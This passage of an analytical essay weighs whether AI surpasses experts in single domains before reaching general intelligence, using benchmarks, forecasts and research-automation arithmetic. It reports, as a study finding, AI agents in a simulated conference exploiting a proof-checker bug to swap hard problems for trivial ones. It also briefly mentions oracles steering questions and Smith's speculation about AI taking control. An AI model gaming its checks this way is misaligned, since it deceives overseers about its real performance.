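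| Recursive improvement | AI improves the next generation of AI | Tests may not keep up with the systems; physical experiments take time | AI that helps to write and run tests |

Governments could also slow all four deliberately, for example after a serious accident, although economic and military competition would push the other way.

The step from AGI to superintelligence looks short because computers can copy software perfectly. The paper estimates that each year hardware gets about 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply the work that computers can do by about 11 a year, which the paper rounds down to ten. After ten years at that rate, developers could run ten billion copies of a model for every one they can run today, which is more copies than there are people.

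The paper uses the same arithmetic to answer the worry that research gets harder. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades. At tenfold growth a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. They would still have to wait for experiments, because more software does not speed up cells or chemical reactions.

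Another friction, the "abstraction barrier", bears directly on creativity. Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors, suggests that AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. According to the paper, a modern model is highly unlikely to pass a harder version of Hassabis's test, in which it would have to arrive at general relativity from the usual quantity of text, all written before Newton. If the barrier is real, single models might stall near the human level while huge groups of them became superhuman through numbers and speed. Such a group might outperform a whole research field on existing questions but still depend on people for new ideas. That would be an odd kind of superintelligence, because the paper also suggests that ASI may have to be able to change a conceptual framework.

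The evaluation problem is easier to observe. In a simulated mathematics conference, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Strong systems can thus quickly make a flawed test useless, and a test of general superhuman ability would have many more places for flaws.

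None of the four pathways requires AGI first. More computing power, better algorithms, groups of agents and AI-assisted research can each make a system better than the experts in one field while it remains incompetent in others. The paper also reports fairly broad agreement that today's basic methods will not reach AGI without additions such as continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after training. If AGI needs such an addition and domain superintelligence does not, that is a reason to expect domain superintelligence first.

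Google's own researchers disagree about whether groups of agents come after AGI. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, argue that AGI itself may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They compare this to the evolution of multicellular life and human culture. The idea is close to the Princeton group's society of specialists, but *From AGI to ASI* points out that the specialists in today's AI groups are often the same general model with different instructions, and that most of the gain comes from working in parallel rather than from specialising.

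### How much does learning one field help with another?

The best argument that general intelligence comes first is that knowledge transfers between fields. Someone who has learned statistics for biology already knows much of what they need for economics. If AI benefits in the same way, a developer who trains one model on everything has much less to teach it in each field.

A simple model shows how much depends on the amount of transfer. Suppose there are ten equally difficult fields. Matching a typical person in a field takes 50 units of effort, and surpassing the best experts takes 120. One developer puts everything into one field, while another divides the same budget *B* equally among all ten. If a fraction τ of the effort spent on each field also counts towards every other field, the generalist's effective effort in each is

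0.1*B* + 0.9τ*B*.

With τ at 50%, the generalist matches typical people everywhere at a budget of 91, before the specialist surpasses the experts at 120. With τ at 10%, the generalist needs a budget of 263, so the specialist surpasses the experts long before AGI. The order switches when τ is about 35%.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, cites humans as evidence that transfer can be very large. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he notes that about eight billion people have essentially the same brain design. It evolved on the African savannah, and people have since used it, without modification, to invent farming, computers and rockets. An ordinary person can also get better at piloting a new kind of remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice. Byrnes expects AGI to be equally versatile, so a copy that wanted to do industrial design would learn how.

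General models may also attract more funding. A model that is useful to lawyers, programmers and students has more customers to pay for its training than one that only designs bridges, so assuming equal budgets probably overestimates the specialized model.

However, the model assumes that every field is equally hard to master. Some are much easier for AI, so transfer can raise a generalist above the experts in its best field while it is still weak in its worst. *From AGI to ASI* concedes this for individual tasks, and transfer makes it more likely to be true of whole fields. Specialists can also benefit from transfer, because developers can start with a general model, as the Princeton group did, and add training in one field. Training in one field can interfere with performance in another, as Goldfeder and his colleagues warned. People show that a very versatile learner is possible, but they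 take years to become experts, and nearly all of them specialise.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, uses the history of AI to argue for general methods (Sutton, 2019). He describes a pattern that has recurred over 70 years. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a method that relies on large amounts of computing, through search or learning, overtakes the system.

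In chess, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models that did much more computation beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Similar things happened later in Go and computer vision. Sutton concludes that developers should build in methods for discovering things rather than what people have already discovered. By this standard, the Princeton group repeats an old mistake by training a model on a graph of medical facts.

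But a general method doesn't have to produce a general system. The winning systems in Sutton's chess and Go examples were specialists. AlphaZero fits his lesson because it learned by playing against itself instead of studying human games, yet it could only play board games. The lesson is about how to build AI, and a developer could follow it in a single domain.

Sutton's account also gives some support to the view that superintelligence comes first in particular domains. He says that building in human knowledge "always helps in the short term", but general methods win once computing becomes cheap enough, which took 20 years longer in Go than in chess. If hand-built knowledge made a specialized medical AI better than the best doctors before then, domain superintelligence would have come first, even if a general model overtook the specialized one a few years later.

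*From AGI to ASI* qualifies the lesson in a similar way. Adding computing power to a naive search fails in nearly every serious domain, including chess, because there are too many possibilities. Programs improved by using assumptions about which possibilities were worth searching. These assumptions save a lot of computation, but they usually limit how well a system performs on problems that do not fit them. This is the usual trade-off between specialists and generalists, and it puts specialists ahead at first.

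### Does real expertise need general knowledge?

Many experts use knowledge from far outside their field. Suppose a roofer stops taking his blood pressure tablets. They may be too expensive, he may have read something frightening about them, or they may make him dizzy on a ladder. A good doctor considers all three possibilities, which requires knowing something about prices, the news and roofing. An AI that knew only medicine might miss them and recommend a higher dose. If the best doctors constantly rely on this kind of understanding, an AI could not surpass them without much of the knowledge that AGI needs.

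But a system can know a lot about the world and still do only one job, like Drexler's translation service. The medical AI has to know that ladders are dangerous, but it does not have to repair a roof, manage a business or write a novel. AGI has to be competent at most cognitive work, which is a much stronger requirement than knowing enough to do medicine.

The argument is also stronger in some fields than in others. A proof about prime numbers rarely depends on prices or the news, so an AI could outdo the best mathematicians while knowing very little about everyday life. Skill in management, law or politics depends much more on outside knowledge. An AI that surpassed the best people in those fields might be so broad that it was nearly AGI already, in which case AGI would follow soon after.

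### From tools to agents

In 2016 the independent writer Gwern Branwen gave a different reason to expect narrow systems to lose out. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares tool AIs, which only calculate and leave people to approve and carry out every action, with agent AIs, which act for themselves. Gwern argues that tools will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable.

An agent is more efficient than a tool because it doesn't wait for a person to approve each step. If an AI system needs one minute for each step of a project and a person takes an hour to approve it, 100 steps take more than four days. An agent would finish in an hour and 40 minutes. The argument that agents are also more intelligent depends on learning. A tool for finding drugs might rank a thousand chemicals and stop, while an agent could test ten of them, learn from the results and choose the next ten.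 Gwern argues that deciding what to look at or try next is itself a skill that a system can learn by reinforcement, so an agent can become a better learner than a tool.

A related post, *Tools want to become agents*, shows how a tool could become an agent without anyone planning it. Suppose a company asks an AI tool for the best way to double its sales using only the company's resources. The AI is one of those resources and may be more capable than any of the others, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge of sales.

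Experience supports the forecast that people would want agents. *From AGI to ASI* mentions an AI-assisted project that moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, a pace that would be unworkable if a person had to approve each line. Agency can also encourage broader abilities, since an agent in charge of sales will soon have to deal with contracts, angry customers and late deliveries.

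Still, agency and generality are different. AlphaGo chose its own moves and learned from their results, but only in Go. The drug-finding agent could be better than any chemist at its task and useless at everything else. Conversely, *From AGI to ASI* allows that a superintelligent "oracle" could answer questions on any subject without pursuing long-term goals. The paper still predicts that commercial pressure will favour agents, and warns that an oracle trained to predict well would have an incentive to steer people towards questions with predictable answers. Gwern's argument is a good reason to expect future AI to act for itself, but it doesn't show how general that AI will be when it first outperforms experts.

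### A sudden jump from a new kind of AI

Byrnes has the most dramatic version of the general-first forecast. He does not think that language models will ever become AGI. His standard is high: an AGI should be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. He expects AGI to come from a new paradigm, and his forecast goes like this:

1. Human intelligence depends on a fairly simple learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a small genome, and the cortex, its outer layer, consists largely of about 100 million repetitions of a similar unit.
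2. Researchers will eventually find an algorithm of this kind. Byrnes guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away.
3. It will need very little computing power. One graphics card of the kind people buy for video games might be enough to train a system with human-level ability.
4. Once the approach looks promising, superintelligence will follow within two years, after at most about 30 person-years of work. A single training run might even go from unimpressive to superintelligent.

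Byrnes expects the last step to be quick because of how such a system would learn. A language model gets most of its ability from imitating human text, so it can quickly reach the level of existing knowledge, but it is unclear how it would get much further. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. The hard part would be getting it to human-level understanding, just as it was hard to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player but easy to take it far beyond that. Developers could then make the system larger and faster, and copy it.

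Byrnes uses "superintelligence" to mean the ability to figure things out rather than a store of facts. He pictures a million fast, enhanced copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. They might know nothing about cryptocurrency, but after a day of study they would understand it better than any expert. In this scenario, one general learner becomes superhuman in whichever field it takes up, so nobody builds a separate superintelligence for each field.

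An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a powerful algorithm by now. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. A stronger objection is that AI systems can benefit from speed, memory and copying before they reach human-level intelligence. These advantages can make up for a system's weaknesses, so that it becomes superhuman at some things while still poor at others, as language models have. Byrnes answers that slow progress requires a bottleneck that hundreds of person-years of experiments would not remove, and he cannot think of one for brain-like AI. The delays described in *From AGI to ASI* could be such bottlenecks, but waiting for experiments would slow new discoveries in biology much more than it would slow an AI system learning what biologists already know.

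The mathematics of 2026 counts against another part of the forecast. Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, and not to become autonomous researchers. An internal Claude model then found the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. Byrnes had also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that can go unsolved for years even though its solution may turn out to be elegant. Alpöge and Claude proved it within months of his last update to the essay, in July 2026, and the proof was far from elegant. These results make it risky to assume that the current paradigm is about to reach its limit, though they do not show that a language model could run a company.

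Even if Byrnes is right about the new paradigm, domain superintelligence could still come first. He predicts a very short gap between AGI and general superintelligence, but his forecast also leaves 5 to 25 years for language models and specialist systems to improve. It doesn't rule out their surpassing the best experts in mathematics or medicine during that time. AlphaZero, his model for the sudden jump, was itself a specialist.

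## Which order has progress followed so far?

AI has become superhuman in several single domains before reaching any AGI that most people recognise, which fits the domain-first view's prediction about the order of milestones. But many of the recent superhuman results came from broadly trained models rather than specialists, which fits the general-first view's prediction about the kind of system that reaches them.

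### What each view predicts

On the domain-first view, AI surpasses the best experts in at least one major field while it is still worse than a typical person at much ordinary cognitive work. Supporters such as the Princeton group also expect specialist models to do this. On the general-first view, AI matches typical people at most cognitive work before it surpasses the best experts in any major field. Its supporters also expect broadly trained models to overtake specialist models, because what a model learns in one field helps it in others.

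The predictions about which milestone comes first contradict each other, but we couldn't tell from either one which kind of system does best. A broadly trained model could surpass the best mathematicians and still miscount the mugs in a photograph. Superintelligence in one domain would then have come before artificial general intelligence, but in a broadly trained model rather than a specialized one.

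### From specialists to generalists

Until 2022 nearly all superhuman AI was specialised. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in 2016. AlphaZero became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi the following year, though it needed separate training for each. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 got a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in CASP, a blind contest in predicting protein structures. A score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement. These systems fit both domain-first predictions, except that none covers a major field.

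After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, general AI models began to outperform specialized ones. In 2023 Med-PaLM 2, a Google language model with extra medical training, scored 86.5% on the US medical licensing questions in MedQA. Later that year GPT-4, which had no extra medical training, scored 90.2% when Microsoft researchers gave it better instructions and examples and combined several of its answers.

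Something similar happened in programming. OpenAI prepared a model, o1-ioi, for the 2024 informatics olympiad and gave it a hand-designed strategy for choosing which programs to submit. It scored 213 points out of 600 under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's later general model o3 scored 396 on the same problems under the same limit, enough for a gold medal, without the special strategy. In both cases the general model had an advantage because it was newer or larger. Specialist training might have improved the newer model's results further, but developers often find that the next general model makes such work unnecessary.

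Robot control is a more recent example. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot software, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system designed for robots. The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, rates 382 points higher than its coding ability predicts, which makes its odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark about nine times as good as expected. Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their general models specifically for robots. If so, the leader is a general model with specialist training, and its success is weaker evidence that skill transfers between fields.

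General models have not replaced every specialized system. A language model still predicts protein structures and chooses chess moves better by running AlphaFold or a chess engine than by working out the answer itself.

### Three years of the mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) allows a closer comparison because it has new problems every year and both kinds of system have attempted them. Contestants, all under 20, write six proofs in two 4.5-hour sessions. Each proof is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

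| Year | System | Type | Score | Contestants with 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialists | 28 together | 1 |
| 2025 | Experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI | General language models | 35 each | 5 |
| 2025 | Publicly available models | General language models | Below 17 | 5 |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | Language model | 42 | 7 |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI | General language models | 42 each | 7 |
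| 2026 | Axiom Math's model | Specialist | 42 | 7 |

Both 2024 systems came from Google DeepMind. AlphaProof had learned to write proofs in Lean through reinforcement learning, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and one solution took three days. The systems solved four problems and finished one point short of a gold medal, well above any general language model of the time.

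A year later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the contestants' time limit. Each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* considers the most impressive part to be OpenAI's statement that its model used only general-purpose techniques and was not specific to the olympiad. Google's model was a version of Gemini with some additional mathematical material. But Aristotle, a specialized system from the company Harmonic that proves theorems in Lean, also solved five.

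The publicly available models in 2025 were much weaker. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions before the answers can enter their training data, found that they all scored below 40%.

Both experimental models failed on the sixth problem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes it as very hard and requiring creativity and abstraction, whereas "do the obvious thing" was enough for the fifth. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that five teenagers got perfect scores that year. The models' results look like AI solving without creating, but the evidence is only one problem, and the gap closed within a year.

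In July 2026 dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, solved all six Olympiad problems. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that it was the lightest model in its family. Huawei also announced a perfect score. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four more models, including one from the specialist company Axiom Math, and that all four got the full 42 points. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

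The specialists' lead lasted about a year. By 2026 both kinds of system had reached the maximum score of 42, so the olympiad could no longer show which was better. It also can't show that AI is superhuman, since the best teenagers score 42 too. The evidence for that comes from the open problems that AI settled later in 2026, mostly with generalist systems.

### Easy questions, many times over

The same models still make mistakes that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 short questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants.

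The researchers deliberately looked for weaknesses. They kept an original question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three of four people answered it correctly without tools. They also measured consistency by estimating how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

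| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Small error rates add up quickly over 16 tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly across questions, it would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it tends to fail the same few questions every time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

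About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging which way an arrow points or miscounting objects. Longer reasoning did little to prevent these. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise.

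However, people make mistakes on these questions too. A single person was right 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final test, so the best models do better than a person on one try. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to repeat the questions, so the test does not show that the best models are less reliable than people. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time, with random errors, would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real people's errors probably cluster, as the models' do, so the true figure may be higher.

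The results show that models and people find different things hard. In a larger set of 315 candidate questions, people scored lowest on mathematics and symbols (76%) and highest on vision (84%). The models' scores were in the opposite order, from 98% on mathematics and symbols down to 83% on vision. The models' figures come only from the final questions, so only the order of the scores can be compared.

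AGI is usually defined by comparing AI with a typical person, and by that standard these results are more favourable to AI than the headline about its failures suggests. The best models were right more often than the people were, even on questions chosen to make models fail. But each question takes a person a minute or two, so the test leaves out most of what makes a job difficult, such as keeping track of a project for months or learning from colleagues.

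### Robots and laundry

The gaps are larger in physical tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes, making 100 scored attempts per model.

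GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano and got every sum right on an abacus. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack. None managed to put any laundry in the washing machine.

This is an instance of Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that abstract reasoning is easier for machines than the perception and movement that people hardly notice. Whether it matters for AGI depends on the definition. Loading a dishwasher is mainly a physical task, so a system that fails at it could still qualify by the usual standard, which concerns cognitive tasks, but not under OpenAI's definition, which taken literally includes manual work.

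Language models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. In earlier experiments, Anthropic found that they mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. The robotics company XDOF has since tested models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done. Controlling real robots is still slow and expensive, though. On the hardest tasks in another benchmark, the leading language model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 in computing, according to Playground's calculations.

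### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. For each task, they compare the model's score *x* with the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how much people differ:

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ.

A *z* of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the average person in the comparison group. They limit *z* to the range from −3 to 3, so that one enormous score does not swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the model's *z* values across all *N* tasks:

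*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − average *z*)²].

A model that is equally good or equally bad at everything has a *J* of zero. The worked example uses AIME, the school mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of Chollet's visual puzzles.

| Model | *z* in mathematics | *z* in visual puzzles | Average | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

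With only two tasks, *J* is half the difference between the two scores. It fell because the newer model improved more at its weaker task. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about Gemini, and two tasks could hardly show whether AI in general is becoming smoother.

The comparison groups also differ. The people who take AIME are unusually good at mathematics, while those who tried the visual puzzles were closer to the general population. Most ordinary adults would solve few AIME problems, so compared with them, both models would be much further ahead in mathematics and would look more jagged.

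The limit of 3 also means the index can show a model becoming smoother while the model pulls further ahead of people in its best domain, which is a problem for anyone interested in superintelligence. Suppose one model is 10 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and one below it in vision, and its successor is 20 above in mathematics and exactly average in vision. The gap between the two abilities grows from 11 to 20, but *J* falls from 2 to 1.5 because the index counts anything above 3 as 3.

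The full profile is more useful than the index for comparing the two orderings, because the index is a single number that measures only the spread. AGI depends on how many tasks are still below the human average, and domain superintelligence depends on the highest scores, both of which the profile shows.

### Has superintelligence already arrived?

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in early 2026, in an essay that Asia Times reprinted, that superintelligence has come before artificial general intelligence. Long before language models, computers could calculate and remember far better than people, but they lacked language, pattern recognition and the ability to work with concepts. Smith says that AI now has these at roughly the human level, and that the combination lets it do mental work no person can, such as reading a whole scientific literature in minutes or being an expert in every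 subject at once.

Smith accepts that AI is jagged, but points out that people are too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than we do, and nobody concludes that we aren't really intelligent. He also suggests that AI may never get much better than people at judgement and intuition, because people may already be close to the limit. His example is Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but whose opinions about where to have lunch are probably those of any fairly clever person.

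In April 2025, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, but thought people could credibly call them "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He described them as superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but so unreliable in others that it took human expertise to find out where they could help.

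Other people think neither AGI nor superintelligence has arrived. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* defines superintelligence as exceeding the best people in nearly all cognitive domains, and treats it as still to come. Specialists said in Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* that Google's Gemini 3 scoring 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, did not mean AGI had arrived. Such a test measures a model's greatest strengths, while AGI depends at least as much on its weaknesses.

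Smith and Scientific American disagree mainly about words. Both could accept that AI reads faster than anyone alive and also fails at some easy tasks. Smith calls that superintelligence, while Scientific American reserves the term for a system that is better than people at nearly everything. The disagreement over Mollick's "Jagged AGI" is also partly about words, because it depends on how much unreliability the term allows. But researchers could settle part of it by measuring how AI compares with typical people on a fair sample of cognitive tasks, which nobody has done. Neither the olympiad nor *Humanity's First Exam* is a fair sample, since the first favours the models' strengths and the second targets their weaknesses.

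Smith also raises some factual questions that agreeing on definitions would not settle. One is whether judgement has a ceiling not far above the human level. He considers this possible, and it would make general superintelligence in Bostrom's sense impossible, or at least much less impressive than most people expect. Another is whether today's AI could take control of the planet if it had permanent autonomy, long-term memory, capable robots and an automated supply chain. Smith bets that it could, but admits he might be wrong.

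The order so far depends on which definition of AGI is used. If AGI arrived in April 2025, it came before AI surpassed the best mathematicians, because five teenagers still outscored the leading models that July. The same is true if AGI arrived in February 2026. By around then, according to an article that Smith quotes, AI tools had helped move about 100 of Erdős's problems onto the solved list since October, but mostly by finding existing solutions. In at least two cases a model had produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human help, which was impressive but not beyond the best mathematicians. If AGI had still not arrived in December 2026, domain superintelligence came first in mathematics, at least for solving problems that other people have stated.

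So someone who believes AGI is already here should conclude that the general-first forecast was right about mathematics, while someone who believes AGI is years away should conclude the opposite, even if they agree about every result on record.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of advanced AI range from a few years to several decades, partly because forecasters are asked very different questions. For *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic asked its staff and the American public about a scientific discovery. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about jobs. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

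| Who answered, and when | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | Will AI be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% expect it |
| US adults, August 2026 | The same | 39% expect it |
| Experts, April and May 2026 | If it happens this century, when will AI outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation? | Median of 2050 |
| Superforecasters, April and May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047 |

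A Nobel-level discovery requires excellence in one field, while the panel's milestone requires AI to beat very good professionals in every occupation on the list. A single occupation in which AI still fell short would delay the milestone, even if AI had overtaken people in all the others. The usual standard for AGI is much easier to meet because AI only has to match typical people at most cognitive tasks. A forecaster could therefore expect AGI decades before 2047. Neither survey included a question about when AGI would arrive by that standard.

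Different people answered the two surveys, and the panel answered before the famous proofs of 2026, so the surveys together don't establish that forecasters expect superhuman science first and general ability much later. Finding out which order they expect would require asking the same people both questions.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differ about how fast it will improve. Staff know more about the company's research, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and staff benefit if others share their optimism.

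Hassabis also disagrees with the panel. In October, he expected AGI within two to three years. A system that met his strict standard for AGI should be able to do any mainly non-physical job at least as well as a good professional. The panel's median dates for AI that can do this are nearly 20 years later than his dates for AGI.

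## Does superhuman AI research lead straight to general intelligence?

A superhuman chess program doesn't help with medicine, but a superhuman AI researcher could build systems that are good at chess, medicine and much else. AI research is therefore the one domain in which superintelligence might lead quickly to general superintelligence. How quickly depends partly on creativity, because a system that could only solve the problems it was given would still need people to decide what to work on.

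### How a specialist could build a generalist

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. Such a machine would already be a general superintelligence, but his argument relies only on its skill at design. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a specialised version of the argument in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, claiming that automating AI research would be enough to set off an explosion, even if AI could not do every other kind of work.

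The argument has three steps:

1. Developers train a system until it is better at machine learning research than the best people, even if it is poor at many other things.
2. The system finds better ways to train AI and uses them to build successors that are better researchers.
3. Eventually these methods produce a system that far exceeds people in virtually every domain.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then "most likely build even smarter AIs".

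A builder doesn't need the abilities of the thing it builds. AlphaGo's programmers could not have beaten Lee Sedol at Go. But they needed a way to tell whether AlphaGo was improving, and they could do that by counting its wins. An AI that does AI research would need a similar test for every field in which its successors were supposed to excel.

The specialist would also be less narrow than a chess engine. The systems that now help with AI research are language models, which read papers, write software and discuss results. One of them might meet an undemanding definition of AGI before it surpassed the best researchers, in which case AGI would come first even on this route.

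### Does AI research need new ideas?

Much AI research consists of solving problems. For example, a researcher wants a model to predict text better with the same amount of computing, and a proposed change either helps or doesn't. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks this makes the work similar to the mathematics AI excels at. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes his argument that both fields offer many easy gains to a researcher who is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from neighbouring areas.

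*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives some evidence about where past gains came from. Patel and Jerry Han trained small models on different combinations of the public datasets and training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Improving data often means filtering it in a new way, training a model and measuring the result, which an automated researcher could do thousands of times without a new concept. However, Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. They also think the main achievement of model design research was making much larger training runs possible, which their measure of efficiency leaves out.

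Other advances look more like creating. Pretraining loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about the same for OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3. Yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A system told to lower pretraining loss would have had no reason to invent reasoning models, so somebody had to decide that something else was worth improving. But a system told more broadly to raise test scores might have found the same method, since its ingredients already existed. The amount of creating that AI research requires therefore depends on how broadly people state the goal.

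OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This is not clear evidence that AI lacks judgement, because a company might keep those decisions for people as a safety measure. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

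### The slowest part of the work

Suppose AI does a share *p* of the research *s* times as fast as people, while the rest continues at human speed. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If 80 days of a 100-day project are solving and AI does that part 50 times as fast, those 80 days shrink to 1.6 and the other 20 don't change. The project then takes 21.6 days, so research speeds up about 4.6 times. If 95 days are solving, the project takes 6.9 days and the speedup is about 14.5 times.

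| Share that is solving | AI solves 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

A modest improvement in an AI's creativity can speed up research more than an enormous improvement in its solving. If solving is 80% of the work and AI does it 50 times faster than humans, research goes 4.6 times faster. Solving everything instantly would raise that factor only to five. Keeping the 50-fold speed but having AI take over half of the remaining human work would raise it to about 8.5.

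The formula assumes that the amount of human judgement stays fixed, but it may fall or rise. A laboratory that can test every idea doesn't have to choose among them so carefully, but it also produces more results for people to interpret.

OpenAI's agents are still well short of doing 80% of the work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If AI did 46% of all research 50 times as fast, research overall would go only 1.8 times as fast. The actual speedup would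 be smaller, because someone has to find and repair the failures.

Computing power is another constraint. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, human or artificial, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Fifty times as much labour with the same computers gives 8.6 times the progress. This model has no ceiling, unlike Amdahl's law, but the returns diminish quickly. Getting ten times the progress from labour alone would take about 66 times the labour.

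### Seven times faster

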